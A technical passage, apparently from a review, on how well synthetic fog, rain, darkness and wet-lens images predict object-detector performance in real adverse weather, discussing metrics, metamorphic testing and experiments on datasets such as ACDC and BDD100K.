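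The study's 95% range for pedestrians, 35.21% to 36.4%, describes the average over the 100 draws. With 400 draws from the same test set, the range would be half as wide, even though the test would include no new streets.

### Relative mAP in NRTK

Relative mAP gives a graded score instead of a pass or fail. NRTK's haze tutorial computes it at 30 haze factors from 0 to 4. The score falls almost linearly and reaches zero at a factor of about 2.5. The single motorcycle is no longer detected at a factor of about 0.5. People are the most robust class, and medium-sized objects are still detected at higher haze factors than small ones.

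Newer versions of the tutorials call the score "absolute mAP". NRTK's *Demonstrating Affine Transformations* has the older term in version 0.25.0 and the newer one in version 0.27.0. In the haze tutorial, only the name has changed. NRTK's current code still treats the detections on the clear image as the truth, and an unaltered image scores 1.0. A reader who took "absolute" to mean a comparison with human labels would think the detector much better than anyone has shown it to be.

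The curve for cars probably declines slowly because the cars near the bottom of the photograph are close to the camera and therefore large. The tutorial attributes the slow decline to a depth map that puts less haze at the bottom, but its code uses the depth map only for the example pictures, and the 30 scored images have uniform haze.

Relative mAP counts false alarms on the seed image as real objects. For example, a detector might find all eight cars in a clear photograph and also report two shadows as cars. If adding fog removes only those two false detections, relative recall falls to 80% even though the output is more accurate.

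Some new false alarms don't affect the score. The clear drone photograph has no detected traffic light, so the average precision for that class is undefined, and the software returns −1 and leaves the class out of the mean. The false traffic light beside the motorcycle therefore doesn't lower the overall score. The count of new objects would include it, so it makes sense to report L, N and R together with the curve.

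### The objection to changing the whole image

Shuai Wang and Zhendong Su presented MetaOD in 2019, which tests detectors by inserting an object into an image. The insertion changes only one part of the image and never covers an existing object. They tested eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, on 292,206 such images. The insertion changed the detections of other objects in 13.1% of them. In one street scene, adding a vehicle made a detector miss a cyclist and several cars it had detected before.

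Wang and Su object to tests that apply weather to entire images. They write that such tests are not designed to pinpoint detection failures, and that the added weather doesn't suit every photograph. Fog, for example, would be unrealistic in a photograph of a kitchen. They also exclude extreme cases from their own test, since an image that is hard for people will be hard for detectors too.

The second point is right, and TigAug's night scenes with sun glare show that it also applies to road photographs. Testers can fix this by choosing seed images separately for each operator, for example by not adding flare to night scenes or fog to tunnels, and a car detector doesn't need to be tested on images of kitchens at all.

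Matching boxes one by one shows which objects the detector lost, even if the operator changed every pixel, but not which part of the change was responsible. With synthetic fog, for example, a tester can restore the original pixels in and around a lost object and run the detector again. If it finds the object, the fog over the object probably caused the loss. If it doesn't, fog elsewhere in the image may have mattered. The restored patch has an unnatural edge, so the tester should repeat the check on many objects.

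Pasting a bird into an image also doesn't test whether a detector works in fog. Wang and Su describe insertion tests and weather tests as independent of each other, and a tester can use both. Insertion tests find cases where one object disturbs the detection of another, while weather tests find conditions that affect many objects at once.

### Tolerances and false alarms

The studies would judge the same pair of images differently:

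| Test | Detections compared with | A lost object | A new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | human labels | lowers the score | may lower the score |
| Chowdhury and D'Souza | output on the seed | allowed | violation |
| Wang and Su | output on the seed | violation | violation in some cases |
| NRTK | output on the seed | lowers the score | may lower the score |

Wang and Su require an mAP of exactly 100%, measured against the detector's output on the seed image. A detector can still pass with several extra boxes if they rank below all the correct ones.

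The IoU limit matters even more. A box of width w that shifts only sideways stays within the limit τ up to a shift of

w × (1 − τ) / (1 + τ)

| Required IoU | Sign 20 pixels wide | Lorry 200 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.7 pixels | 67 pixels |
| 0.7 | 3.5 pixels | 35 pixels |
| 0.9 | 1.1 pixels | 11 pixels |

With the limit of 0.9 in the railway test, a two-pixel shift in a small sign's box violates the relation, even though the classifier could still read the sign. Such a strict limit makes more sense for a robot arm that has to grip an object.

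The confidence threshold also produces false alarms. If the threshold is 0.30 and fog lowers a car's confidence from 0.31 to 0.29, the program reports a lost object after a negligible change. To avoid this, the program could use two thresholds, checking only seed boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5 and counting one as lost only if no matching box on the mutant reaches 0.2. A drop this large is more likely to be a real effect of the fog.

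Testers can estimate how many violations such flicker causes by applying a harmless change, such as saving the photograph again with slight compression. If 8% of images violate the relation after compression and 20% do in light fog, fog may account for most of the 20%, but the tester should not attribute all of it to fog. If compression alone causes violations in 18% of images, the tolerances are too tight.

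### Why violations are not a failure rate on the road

The share of images that violate a relation depends on how the tester produced them. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and Su pasted a bird into photographs, either at a random position or near an existing object. With the same detectors, random placement caused errors in 1,454 of 14,850 images (10%), and placement near an object caused errors in 2,529 (17%). In the main experiment, MetaOD also took images that had already caused an error and moved the pasted object to find more errors. This is a good way to collect failures, but it raises the share of images that violate the relation.

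A weather test has the same difficulty, because the tester chooses how much fog to add. Even if the share of violations were correct for each condition and weighted by weather records, it would count images, not dangerous events. A camera may take ten pictures of a pedestrian in the time the car has left to brake. Two detectors that each miss pedestrians in 20% of pictures would have the same violation rate on single images. If the first detector's misses are independent, it misses the pedestrian in all ten pictures about once in ten million encounters. If the second always misses the same 20% of pedestrians, it does so in one encounter out of five.

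The violation rate also counts a lost pedestrian in front of the car the same as a lost parked van across the street, and it leaves out errors that the detector makes on both images. The rate is more useful for comparisons that keep the mutants and tolerances fixed, such as between two versions of a detector. Even then, the tester should label a sample of the images on which the two versions differ, because the more consistent version may only be repeating more of its mistakes.

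## Experiments that train on synthetic weather and test on real weather

Testers who have labelled photographs of real fog can use them to check synthetic fog indirectly. They train one copy of a detector on clear photographs and another partly on synthetic fog, then test both on the real fog photographs. If the second copy does better, it probably learned something from the synthetic images that also applies to real fog, such as how to find a car from faint edges.

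For a fair comparison, both copies of the detector must train on the same number of images. A gain in fog shows better robustness only if it is larger than the gain on clear photographs.

### Useful for training, wrong as a test

Even if training on synthetic fog helps a detector in real fog, testing it on synthetic images can give the wrong failure rate for real fog. Suppose a detector misses 40% of pedestrians in real fog but only 20% in synthetic fog, which lacks camera noise. After training on synthetic fog, it misses 34% in real fog and 6% in synthetic fog. The failure rate in the synthetic test was half the real rate before training and about a sixth of it afterwards.

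Training images don't have to look like weather to improve a detector's performance in it. Michaelis and colleagues got small gains in real bad weather by training on stylised photographs, but such images would not be suitable for estimating a detector's failure rate in snow.

If training on synthetic fog doesn't improve a detector's performance in real fog, that is also weak evidence that the synthetic fog is unrealistic. A detector that has already learned from plenty of foggy photographs may gain nothing from more of them, however realistic they are.

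### Cars from a text-to-image model

Two papers at WACV 2024, a computer-vision conference, report experiments of this kind. In *Time to Shine*, Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll generated whole street scenes with Midjourney, a commercial text-to-image model. They used ChatGPT to write 300 descriptions for each of fog, rain and snow. They generated about 18,000 images, selected 1,538 and labelled only the cars in them.

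They started with four detectors already trained on COCO and trained each one further on 1,024 images. Half of these were always clear photographs. The other half were either more clear photographs or Midjourney pictures of one kind of weather. These are the average precisions for cars, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95:

| Detector | Fog: COCO training only | Fog: clear photographs added | Fog: Midjourney fog added | Clear images: clear → Midjourney training |
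|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.532 | 0.430 → 0.423 |
| FCOS | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.421 | 0.355 → 0.343 |
| RetinaNet | 0.450 | 0.383 | 0.410 | 0.340 → 0.331 |
| SSD | 0.218 | 0.224 | 0.237 | 0.222 → 0.211 |

All four detectors did better in fog after further training on Midjourney images than on additional clear-weather photographs, and slightly worse on clear images. But FCOS and RetinaNet had done even better in fog before any further training, so the Midjourney images only reduced the loss that further training caused. Rothmeier and colleagues consider a comparison with the COCO-trained versions unfair because COCO is so much larger, but it is the comparison that matters to someone choosing a detector to use in fog.

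The fog scores may also include Foggy Cityscapes, a test set with computed fog. A separate test used 200 photographs of severe fog, mostly from Flickr. Faster R-CNN scored 13.9% higher on these photographs after training on Midjourney fog than after training on clear images. The gain was 8.2% on a similar set of snow photographs, and almost none in rain.

Midjourney snow pictures raised Faster R-CNN's average snow score from 0.537 to 0.561, but rain pictures raised it to 0.556 and fog pictures to 0.555, so most of the gain did not depend on the pictures showing snow. The pictures may have helped mainly by showing more varied cars and viewpoints than the clear-weather photographs. A control set of sunny Midjourney scenes would have tested this. The gain in fog depended more on matching the weather. Fog pictures raised the fog score by 0.040, snow pictures by 0.011 and rain pictures by 0.005.

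Faster R-CNN also improved when Rothmeier and colleagues applied simple computed fog at random to a quarter of the additional clear photographs. It gained 0.021 in fog, about half its gain with Midjourney pictures, and did no worse on clear images. Computed snowflakes, rain streaks and drops did not help significantly. Replacing more of the clear photographs with Midjourney pictures improved the results in fog and snow until 80% of the training set was synthetic. Accuracy dropped sharply in every condition when all the training images were synthetic.

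### When real rain fails the same check

The other WACV paper compared several kinds of synthetic weather with real weather as training material. Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues, in *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, trained YOLOv5 on photographs from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. To these they added about 1,000 images for each kind of weather, after checking the labels by hand. The images came from four sources:

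- real photographs of fog, rain and snow;
- clear photographs altered with formulas;
- clear photographs altered by a CycleGAN, a network that learns to turn one kind of picture into another without matched pairs;
- clear photographs altered by style transfer, which gives one picture the look of another.

They tested the detectors on DAWN, a collection of photographs taken in severe weather, and on clear photographs from Udacity. The mAP was as follows:

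| Added to the clear training images | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.482 | 0.519 | 0.506 | 0.487 |
| Real weather | 0.484 | 0.523 | 0.474 | 0.509 |
| Formulas | 0.483 | 0.515 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| CycleGAN | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.495 | 0.488 |
| Style transfer | 0.480 | 0.521 | 0.512 | 0.498 |

Style transfer was the best of the synthetic methods, but it gained at most 0.011. Its training set may also have contained the formula-based images, since the paper describes the set in two different ways. Training on CycleGAN weather made the detector worse in fog and rain. Gupta and colleagues suggest that CycleGAN changed the photographs too much.

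Each row comes from only one trained detector, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Ordinary colour changes, blurring and blending of training images, without added weather, had a larger effect in rain, accounting for 0.028 of the 0.506 in the first row.

The row for real weather shows that this check can be unreliable. Adding real photographs lowered the rain score by 0.032, more than any synthetic set did, so a failure to improve the score does not mean that the added images are unrealistic. The drop is more likely due to chance or to a difference between the rain in BDD100K and the rain in DAWN.

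### Weather added by a diffusion model

In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) edited clear daytime photographs from BDD100K with a diffusion model that follows written instructions, such as "Add dense fog to the image". The method is meant to save labelling work, but they had to check the results by hand because the model sometimes removed objects or produced extreme changes. They discarded 30% of the fog images, 19% of the rain images, 11% of the snow images and 3% of the night images.

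They trained one copy of each detector on clear photographs only, and another on a set of the same size in which half the images had synthetic weather. The test used 250 photographs per condition, from ACDC, a dataset of real adverse weather, and from BDD100K for clear conditions. The mAP@50 changed as follows:

| Test photographs | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv10, medium size |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.635 → 0.728 | 0.375 → 0.372 |
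| Fog | 0.429 → 0.449 | 0.255 → 0.256 |
| Night | 0.345 → 0.413 | 0.182 → 0.169 |
| Rain | 0.348 → 0.375 | 0.192 → 0.182 |
| Snow | 0.413 → 0.435 | 0.224 → 0.215 |

Faster R-CNN improved in every condition, but most on clear photographs, even though it was trained on only half as many of them. The gap between clear and adverse conditions widened for all four adverse conditions in Gurbindo and colleagues' figures, in fog from 0.206 to 0.279, although they write that it narrowed. The detector became more accurate but not more robust, so something other than weather must explain most of the gain. The edited images may have kept it from overfitting the clear training photographs.

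The medium YOLOv10 showed no meaningful improvement, and a smaller version got worse in four of the five conditions. Each score comes from a single training run, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

### Fog and rain from physical models

The largest of these experiments is in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. It trained Faster R-CNN three times for each row below, on about 270,000 images from the Waymo dataset, either clear or with fog from the Clear2Fog generator. The real fog is a set of 1,140 photographs from another dataset, Seeing Through Fog. These are the average mAPs:

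| Training images | Clear | Synthetic fog, 150 m visibility | Synthetic fog, 50 to 300 m | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.335 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.065 |
| Fog, 150 m | 0.293 | 0.319 | 0.305 | 0.063 |
| Fog, 50 to 300 m | 0.308 | 0.319 | 0.312 | 0.059 |

Training on synthetic fog raised the score by about a fifth in synthetic fog at 150 m, but lowered it slightly in real fog and by 0.027 to 0.042 on clear images. The study repeated the test with an older set of synthetic fog images, Multifog KITTI, and again found no gain in real fog, where the score was 0.060 with either clear or fog training.

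The synthetic fog may still be realistic despite these results. The real photographs come from a different region, and all the detectors did so badly on them that the change of place and camera may have hidden any benefit from training on synthetic fog. Fog alone cannot explain the low scores, since a detector trained on part of the real set reached 0.255 on the rest. Testing on clear photographs from the same dataset would have shown how much of the drop was due to fog.

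The study also trained detectors first on synthetic fog and then on real fog. At the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the network, this made the detectors worse than training on real fog alone. At ten times that rate they did slightly better, with a gain of 0.012 for Multifog KITTI and at most 0.006 for Clear2Fog. The study chose this rate by comparing scores on the test photographs and gives only one score for training without synthetic fog, so part of the gain may come from the choice of rate. It also did not test starting with clear Waymo images, which would show whether the fog contributed anything.

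Images that look more realistic to people don't seem to be better for training. In 440 comparisons, 22 people judged Clear2Fog's images more realistic than Multifog KITTI's 93% of the time. But when both methods used the same depth model, detectors trained first on Multifog KITTI images and then on real fog scored 0.279, while those trained first on Clear2Fog images scored 0.259 or 0.272. With three runs each, the scores don't clearly differ.

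Training on synthetic rain gave a similar result. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that adds puddles and reflections as well as streaks and fog. In a survey of 77 people, its images ranked as the most realistic of those from four methods. Training a detector on them did not consistently improve its performance on real photographs from ACDC without reducing its performance on photographs taken in clear weather.

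The same images did help with segmentation, in which a network assigns every pixel to a class. The largest and most consistent gains were for roads and pavements, where the IoU of one network rose by 0.10 and 0.13. Tijink and colleagues point out that their detector detects only objects such as cars and people, not the road surface. Whether synthetic rain is realistic enough therefore depends on what the network has to find. Their generator also leaves out drops on the lens, which are common in ACDC.

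### One generator for training and testing

The gains are much larger when the test images come from the same generator as the training images, as they did for the retrained racing-car detectors. da Silva and Camargo Junior, in *Assessing the Impact of Fog on Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, trained YOLOv8 on 7,892 images from BDD100K and tested it on another 2,008. They made the fog with Foggy-CycleGAN, a program that turns clear photographs into foggy ones, and describe no test on recorded fog. The "fog" in their results is therefore generated in both training and testing. The mAP@50 after 100 passes through the training data was:

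| Training images | Clear test images | Generated fog |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 67.8% | 11.4% |
| Generated fog | 19.6% | 49.7% |
| Both | 65.9% | 47.9% |

Training on generated fog raised the score in generated fog by 38 points. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, training on CycleGAN weather lowered the score in real fog by about one point. The two studies used different detectors and versions of the method, but the contrast shows that a gain on the generator's own images is little evidence of a gain in real fog.

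The result on clear images is also suspicious. The detector trained only on generated fog found traffic lights with an average precision of 46% in that fog but 1.6% in clear air, where they should be easier to see. It may simply have learned to rely on low contrast, but it may also have learned how this generator redraws traffic lights. The Waymo detector trained on fog at 150 m lost only 8% of its score on clear images.

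### How a detector could learn the generator's artefacts

A detector can learn to use anything in its training images that helps it locate objects, including artifacts from the weather generator. For example, the fog equation fades a photograph's noise along with its contrast, so near objects look grainier than the distant background.

Suppose a program adds fog with a visibility of 50 m to a clear photograph whose noise has a standard deviation of 3 pixel values. A car at 10 m keeps 55% of its noise, or 1.6 pixel values. A building at 100 m keeps 0.2%, which is lost when the program rounds the pixel values. The car becomes a grainy patch on a smooth background, and a detector could learn to look for the grain. In real fog, the camera adds noise to the car and the background alike, so this difference would largely disappear.

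Errors in an estimated depth map could give the detector another cue, such as a thin rim of wrongly placed fog around every vehicle. None of the studies above tested whether their detectors used such cues, so artefacts are only a possible explanation for gains on synthetic weather that don't appear on real weather.

A tester can look for this problem by holding out an operator, for example by training on synthetic rain, darkness and blur and testing on synthetic fog. If the detector improves only on the operators it was trained on, it may have learned their peculiarities, or it may have learned something real about rain that doesn't help in fog.

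*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) trains three-dimensional detectors on synthetic weather, withholding either some severities or both some types and some severities, and then tests the same models in real weather. The paper's new method beat an existing one by 2.7 and 3.6 points on average across six kinds of real weather. Both methods used synthetic weather in training, so the comparison doesn't show whether it helped.

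A second generator for the same weather separates the two explanations better. In this invented example, the tester trains three copies of a detector and scores each on the fog of generators A and B:

| Training images | Clear | Fog A | Fog B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Fog A | 58 | 50 | 33 |
| Fog B | 58 | 34 | 49 |

Training on fog A adds 20 points in fog A but only 3 in fog B, so most of the gain is specific to the generator. The two generators should work in different ways, because two programs that both use the fog equation would share the noise cue, and a detector that relied on it would do well in both fogs.

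Gurbindo and colleagues ran an experiment of this type in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained detectors on simulator images with fog added by the diffusion model, then tested them on images with fog rendered by CARLA. Faster R-CNN's mAP@50 rose from 0.635 to 0.781, and the medium YOLOv10's rose from 0.395 to 0.493. The test fog did not come from the diffusion model, so the model's artefacts are unlikely to explain these gains.

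In real fog, however, the same method gained 0.020 with Faster R-CNN and almost nothing with YOLOv10. Unlike the simulator test, the real-fog test also used a different dataset, so the fog may not fully explain the difference in results. Testing with a second generator can reveal that a detector has learned one program's artefacts, but a detector that passes still needs a test on real photographs.

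## Comparisons with real fog, rain, darkness and wet lenses

When a detector has scores on both synthetic and real bad weather, a tester can compare three things:

- the scores themselves, to see whether an mAP of 60 in synthetic fog means about 60 in real fog;
- the ranking of detectors, to see whether the best one in synthetic fog is also the best in real fog;
- the weak scenario, to see whether a detector that does worst in synthetic darkness also does worst at night.

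A synthetic test can get one of these right and the others wrong, as in this invented example:

| mAP | Synthetic fog | Real fog | Synthetic darkness | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 60 | 45 | 66 | 30 |
| Detector B | 54 | 38 | 61 | 24 |
| Detector C | 50 | 33 | 55 | 17 |

The ranking is the same in every column, and the correlation between the two fog columns is almost 1. But the synthetic scores are too high by 15 to 17 points in fog and by 36 to 38 points in darkness. All three detectors score lower in fog than in darkness on the synthetic images, but the reverse is true on the real photographs. A buyer could use this synthetic test to choose A, but a manufacturer could not use it to decide whether A is good enough to drive at night. A developer who relied on it would collect foggy photographs when the detector needs night ones.

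### Chambers that make fog and rain

Ideally, only the weather changes between two photographs of a scene, and fog made indoors comes close to this. Cerema, a French public research centre, runs a fog hall in Clermont-Ferrand. According to *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the hall is 30 m long, 5.5 m wide and 2 m high, and produces two kinds of fog, with average droplet diameters of 2 and 6 micrometres. It also offers rain and night conditions, and an instrument measures visibilities from 5 to 1,000 m once a second, as *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) describes. *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog* (2019) found no other chamber in Europe that produced stable fog of both kinds.

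The image-sensor study placed targets along the hall and recorded them in both fogs at visibilities between 10 and 60 m. It compared an ordinary camera with a gated one, which sends out a flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. This was a comparison of sensors, not of detectors, but the same set-up would allow a direct test of synthetic fog:

1. Photograph the scene without fog and measure the distance to every object.
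2. Fill the hall with fog, record the visibility V and photograph the scene again from the same place, with the same lighting.
3. Apply the fog equation to the clear photograph, with β = 3/V and the measured distances.
4. Run the detector on all three photographs and compare its boxes.

The objects and labels are the same throughout, so if the detector finds a dummy in the computed fog but not in the real fog, the cause must be something missing from the calculation, such as camera noise. The equation describes fog by visibility alone, and repeating the test with both droplet sizes at the same visibility would check whether that is enough.

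The main limit is the length of the hall. At 60 m visibility, an object at the far end, 30 m away, keeps exp(−3 × 30/60) = 22% of its contrast, the same as an object 50 m away on a road with 100 m visibility. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, however, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall is 57 pixels high at 30 m and only 34 at 50 m, so the test in the hall would be too easy unless the tester used a dummy about 1 m tall. The hall also has a wall behind the object, where a real road would continue into the fog.

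In *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Sezgin, Vriesman and colleagues (2023) recorded a target vehicle with camera, radar and lidar in adjustable rain and fog, by day and by night. They too analysed the sensors' signals and developed a method that detects when a signal has deteriorated and estimates how badly.

### Real drops on real glass

Wet lenses are easier to reproduce than fog because a pane of glass and a spray are enough. For *Attentive Generative Adversarial Network for Raindrop Removal from a Single Image* (2017), researchers photographed scenes through two identical panes, one clean and one sprayed, and collected 1,119 pairs of images. The scene had to stay still and the sunlight constant between the two photographs. *R³* (2025) describes a rig that wets a windscreen and scatters drops in the scene beyond it. The cameras take one image just before the water starts and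 another just after.

These projects collected the pairs to train programs that remove rain from images. A tester could also run a detector on both images of a pair and count the lost, new and reclassified objects. This is the same comparison as between a seed image and its mutant, except that real water changed the image.

In moving traffic, the wet and dry images must be taken at the same moment. Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, mounted two cameras behind a chamber with two compartments and kept one compartment dry while a nozzle sprayed the other. They drove around Oxford and recorded about 50,000 pairs, with drops between 1 and 8 mm across. The lenses were 29 mm apart. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this shifts a car 5 m away by about 6 pixels between the two views and a car 29 m away by 1 pixel. A program then aligned the images, though not perfectly.

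They also added computed drops to the dry images, with an operator that bends the view behind each drop and merges neighbouring drops. This allows a comparison of real and synthetic water on the same scenes. The task was not object detection but segmentation of road markings:

| Images | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry lens | 0.627 | 0.918 | 0.594 |
| Real drops | 0.512 | 0.628 | 0.396 |
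| Computed drops on the dry images | 0.364 | 0.595 | 0.287 |

Real and computed drops both seriously impaired the detection of road markings, so the synthetic test correctly identified a wet lens as a weakness of the network. However, it overstated the effect. The computed drops lowered the IoU by 0.307, about one and a half times as much as the real ones. Nearly all of the difference is in precision. The network marked many more false road markings under computed drops, while recall was almost the same. Imperfect alignment can only have lowered the score with real drops, so it doesn't explain the gap.

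The amount of water might explain this, because nobody matched the number and size of the computed drops to the real ones. But the real drops changed the pixel values more. The peak signal-to-noise ratios correspond to a typical difference of 57 pixel values for real drops and 37 for computed ones, although some of the 57 comes from the distance between the lenses. Adjusting the operator until the pixel differences matched would probably have made the synthetic test even harsher.

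The contrast widened when Porav and colleagues added rainy images to the training data, which raised the IoU by 0.254 on computed drops but by only 0.038 on real ones. A developer who tested only on computed drops would have overestimated the improvement on real ones almost sevenfold.

In a later experiment, *Rainy screens*, Porav, Musat and colleagues (2020) used photographs from Cityscapes, a dataset that already had labels. They displayed the photographs on a monitor and photographed them through a tilted pane, first dry and then wet, at about one image per second. A segmentation network scored a mean IoU of 0.79 on the original files, 0.71 on the photographs taken through dry glass and 0.18 on those taken through wet glass. The drop from 0.71 to 0.18 is the fair measure of the water's effect, because photographing the monitor had already lowered the score by 0.08.

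The images stay aligned with the originals, so the same rig could test an object detector with the existing bounding boxes, but it would not reproduce a wet windscreen exactly. The monitor was 320 mm from the lens and the glass about 150 mm, so the drops were about half as blurred as they would be with the camera focused on a distant road. Porav and colleagues report that a rain-removal network trained on these images did poorly on blurred drops, which were missing from its training data. The room was also dark, and since a drop gathers light from a wide angle, some drops may have shown darkness where a drop outdoors would show sky.

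A wet lens lowered the network's score by a third in the stereo experiment and by three quarters in the monitor experiment. The experiments differed in task and network as well as in the water on the lens, but the results show that a synthetic test has no single wet-lens score to match. A comparison needs some measure of the water, such as the share of the image it covers.

### What else changes in recorded weather

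Photographs of natural weather include everything that synthetic operators omit, such as wet roads, spray and headlights reflected by fog. But they are taken on different days from the clear-weather photographs, and often in different places, so a lower score in the rain may have causes besides rain. When it snows, trees are bare, the sun is low and fewer people cycle. Traffic is lighter at night, and drivers keep a greater distance in fog.

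*ACDC* (2021) presents a dataset designed to limit such differences. It contains street scenes recorded in fog, rain, snow and at night, and the same scenes recorded in clear daylight. Each bad-condition recording shows only one of the four conditions, and the dataset includes only the parts where that condition was intense. *ICM* (2026) reports that ACDC has 4,006 images in bad conditions, spread evenly across the four.

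One remaining difference was the camera's position, in front of the windscreen in clear weather and at night but behind it in fog, rain and snow. A comparison of clear and foggy images therefore also includes any effect of the glass, which may reflect the dashboard or carry dirt. Clear-weather photographs taken through the same dry windscreen would separate the effect of the glass from that of the fog.

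Weather can also affect the labels. An annotator who sees only a foggy photograph cannot label a car that the fog hides, so the detector is not penalized for missing it, much as after label filtering. ACDC's annotators used clear recordings of the same scenes, which helps with signs and parked cars but not with moving traffic. ACDC has no boxes for traffic lights or signs, so Gurbindo and colleagues derived them from its segmentation masks with a program that draws a box around each connected region. Two signs that touch in the image could therefore become a single object.

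BDD100K has far more images, but its weather labels are broad. Michaelis and colleagues note that its "rainy" photographs often show only wet roads, and it has few photographs of fog. Other collections are small or have no clear images from the same camera. DAWN contains images of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand, and Foggy Driving has only 101 images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. With a set that small, chance can move a detector's score by several points. The Clear2Fog experiment described earlier had no clear-weather baseline for its photographs from Seeing Through Fog.

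### A test in which real fog did no harm

Mahin and Das trained five detectors on clear daytime photographs from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC. Night lowered mAP@50 by 50 to 63%, rain by 19 to 35% and snow by 16 to 24%. Fog lowered it by at most 3%, and three of the five showed no loss.

The average includes changes that fog can't have caused, so it isn't good evidence that dense fog hardly affects a detector trained without it. Faster R-CNN's average precision for trucks rose from 0.479 on clear photographs to 0.609 on foggy ones. Fog doesn't make trucks easier to see, so the trucks in the foggy photographs must have been easier to detect for some other reason, perhaps because they were closer. The loss formula replaces every gain with zero, so the summary doesn't show such improvements.

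Meanwhile, all five detectors got worse at finding people in fog, by 9 to 13%. The average hides this because the 23 buses in the foggy photographs count as much as the 2,134 cars. The scores for YOLO11m, a medium-sized YOLO detector, change considerably without the two rarer classes:

| Condition | Buses | Trucks | Loss of mAP@50, all four classes | Loss, cars and people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
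| Fog | 23 | 401 | none | 5% |
| Rain | 200 | 553 | 24% | 14% |
| Snow | 68 | 173 | 24% | 4% |
| Night | 57 | 22 | 54% | 27% |

Night is the hardest condition either way, but its loss falls by half, and snow goes from being as harmful as rain to slightly less harmful than fog. The network learned to recognize buses from images of American streets, and ACDC's images come from Switzerland, so some of the loss on buses may be due to differences between American and Swiss buses rather than the weather.

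The rain set has 1,661 images, but ACDC contains only about 1,000 in rain. The set may therefore include other photographs, perhaps the clear ones of the same scenes, which would make rain look less harmful than it is.

A better design would add clear photographs from the target dataset. If a hypothetical detector scored 68 on clear BDD100K photographs, 60 on clear ACDC photographs and 52 on rainy ACDC photographs, only half of the 16-point loss would come from the rain and the change of camera position. ACDC's clear recordings could be used for this test once they had bounding boxes.

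Results from two real datasets can also differ. Faster R-CNN lost 19% of its score in ACDC's rain, but less than 1% in BDD100K's rain when Michaelis and colleagues tested it. They used a stricter score, mAP@50:95, and trained the detector differently, but the wet roads labelled as rain probably explain most of the difference. A synthetic test that matched one of these results would be far from the other.

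### The 2019 check against natural conditions

Michaelis and colleagues wanted to know whether results on their synthetic benchmark help predict performance in natural conditions. Adding stylised copies of the training photographs had raised Faster R-CNN's scores on corrupted images, so they checked whether it also helped in natural weather. They trained new detectors on clear photographs from BDD100K and tested them on photographs labelled "rainy" and "snowy". They ran a separate experiment for day and night.

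Their third test used Foggy Cityscapes. They present it as a test of real-world distortion, but its fog is synthetic, computed at three densities that correspond to visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 m. It is a more careful simulation than the fog in their own benchmark, but a good result on it is still agreement between two synthetic tests. These are the mAP@50:95 scores, with the benchmark result from earlier in the first row:

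| Test images | Ordinary training | Stylised only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes-C, synthetic | 12.2 | 14.7 | 17.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes at 150 m, synthetic | 18.7 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, rain | 27.6 | 21.0 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 18.7 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.5 |

Training on both kinds of image gave the best result in every row, which supports the paper's conclusion that robustness to synthetic and natural distortions is connected. But the gain was about 40% in each synthetic test, compared with 1% in real rain, 3% in real snow and 5% in real night scenes. The gains in real conditions were between 0.4 and 1.0 points, small enough that they could come from randomness in training.

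On both synthetic sets, the detector trained only on stylised images beat the one with ordinary training, but it clearly lost on all three sets of real photographs. A developer choosing between them using Cityscapes-C would have picked the worse one for BDD100K's conditions, while COCO-C would have given the right order.

The reversal is probably related to how mild the real conditions were. Stylised training lowers accuracy on clear BDD100K photographs by about a quarter, and a detector can make up that loss only where weather severely reduces accuracy. Even at night, the hardest of the real conditions, the stylised detector kept 70% of its daytime score, compared with 72% for the ordinary one.

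The experiment compares three ways of training a single type of detector, which is too few to estimate how well rankings agree in general.

### Correlations across many networks

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) addresses the ranking of networks directly, but for segmentation rather than object detection. It evaluates networks trained on Cityscapes, in 26 combinations of architecture and backbone, on the 15 standard corruptions at level 3 and on ACDC, and calculates the correlation between the synthetic and real scores. A correlation of 1 means that the points for all networks lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means that the synthetic score doesn't help predict the real one.

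The ranges in the last column do not come from their paper. They follow from the usual formula for a correlation (Fisher's transformation), treating the 26 networks as independent:

| Synthetic score | Real score on ACDC | Correlation | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | average | 0.76 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | snow | 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | fog | 0.68 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
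| Fog | fog | 0.35 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | night | 0.27 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

The true ranges are wider because many of the networks are different sizes of the same design. There was no synthetic rain to compare with ACDC's rain.

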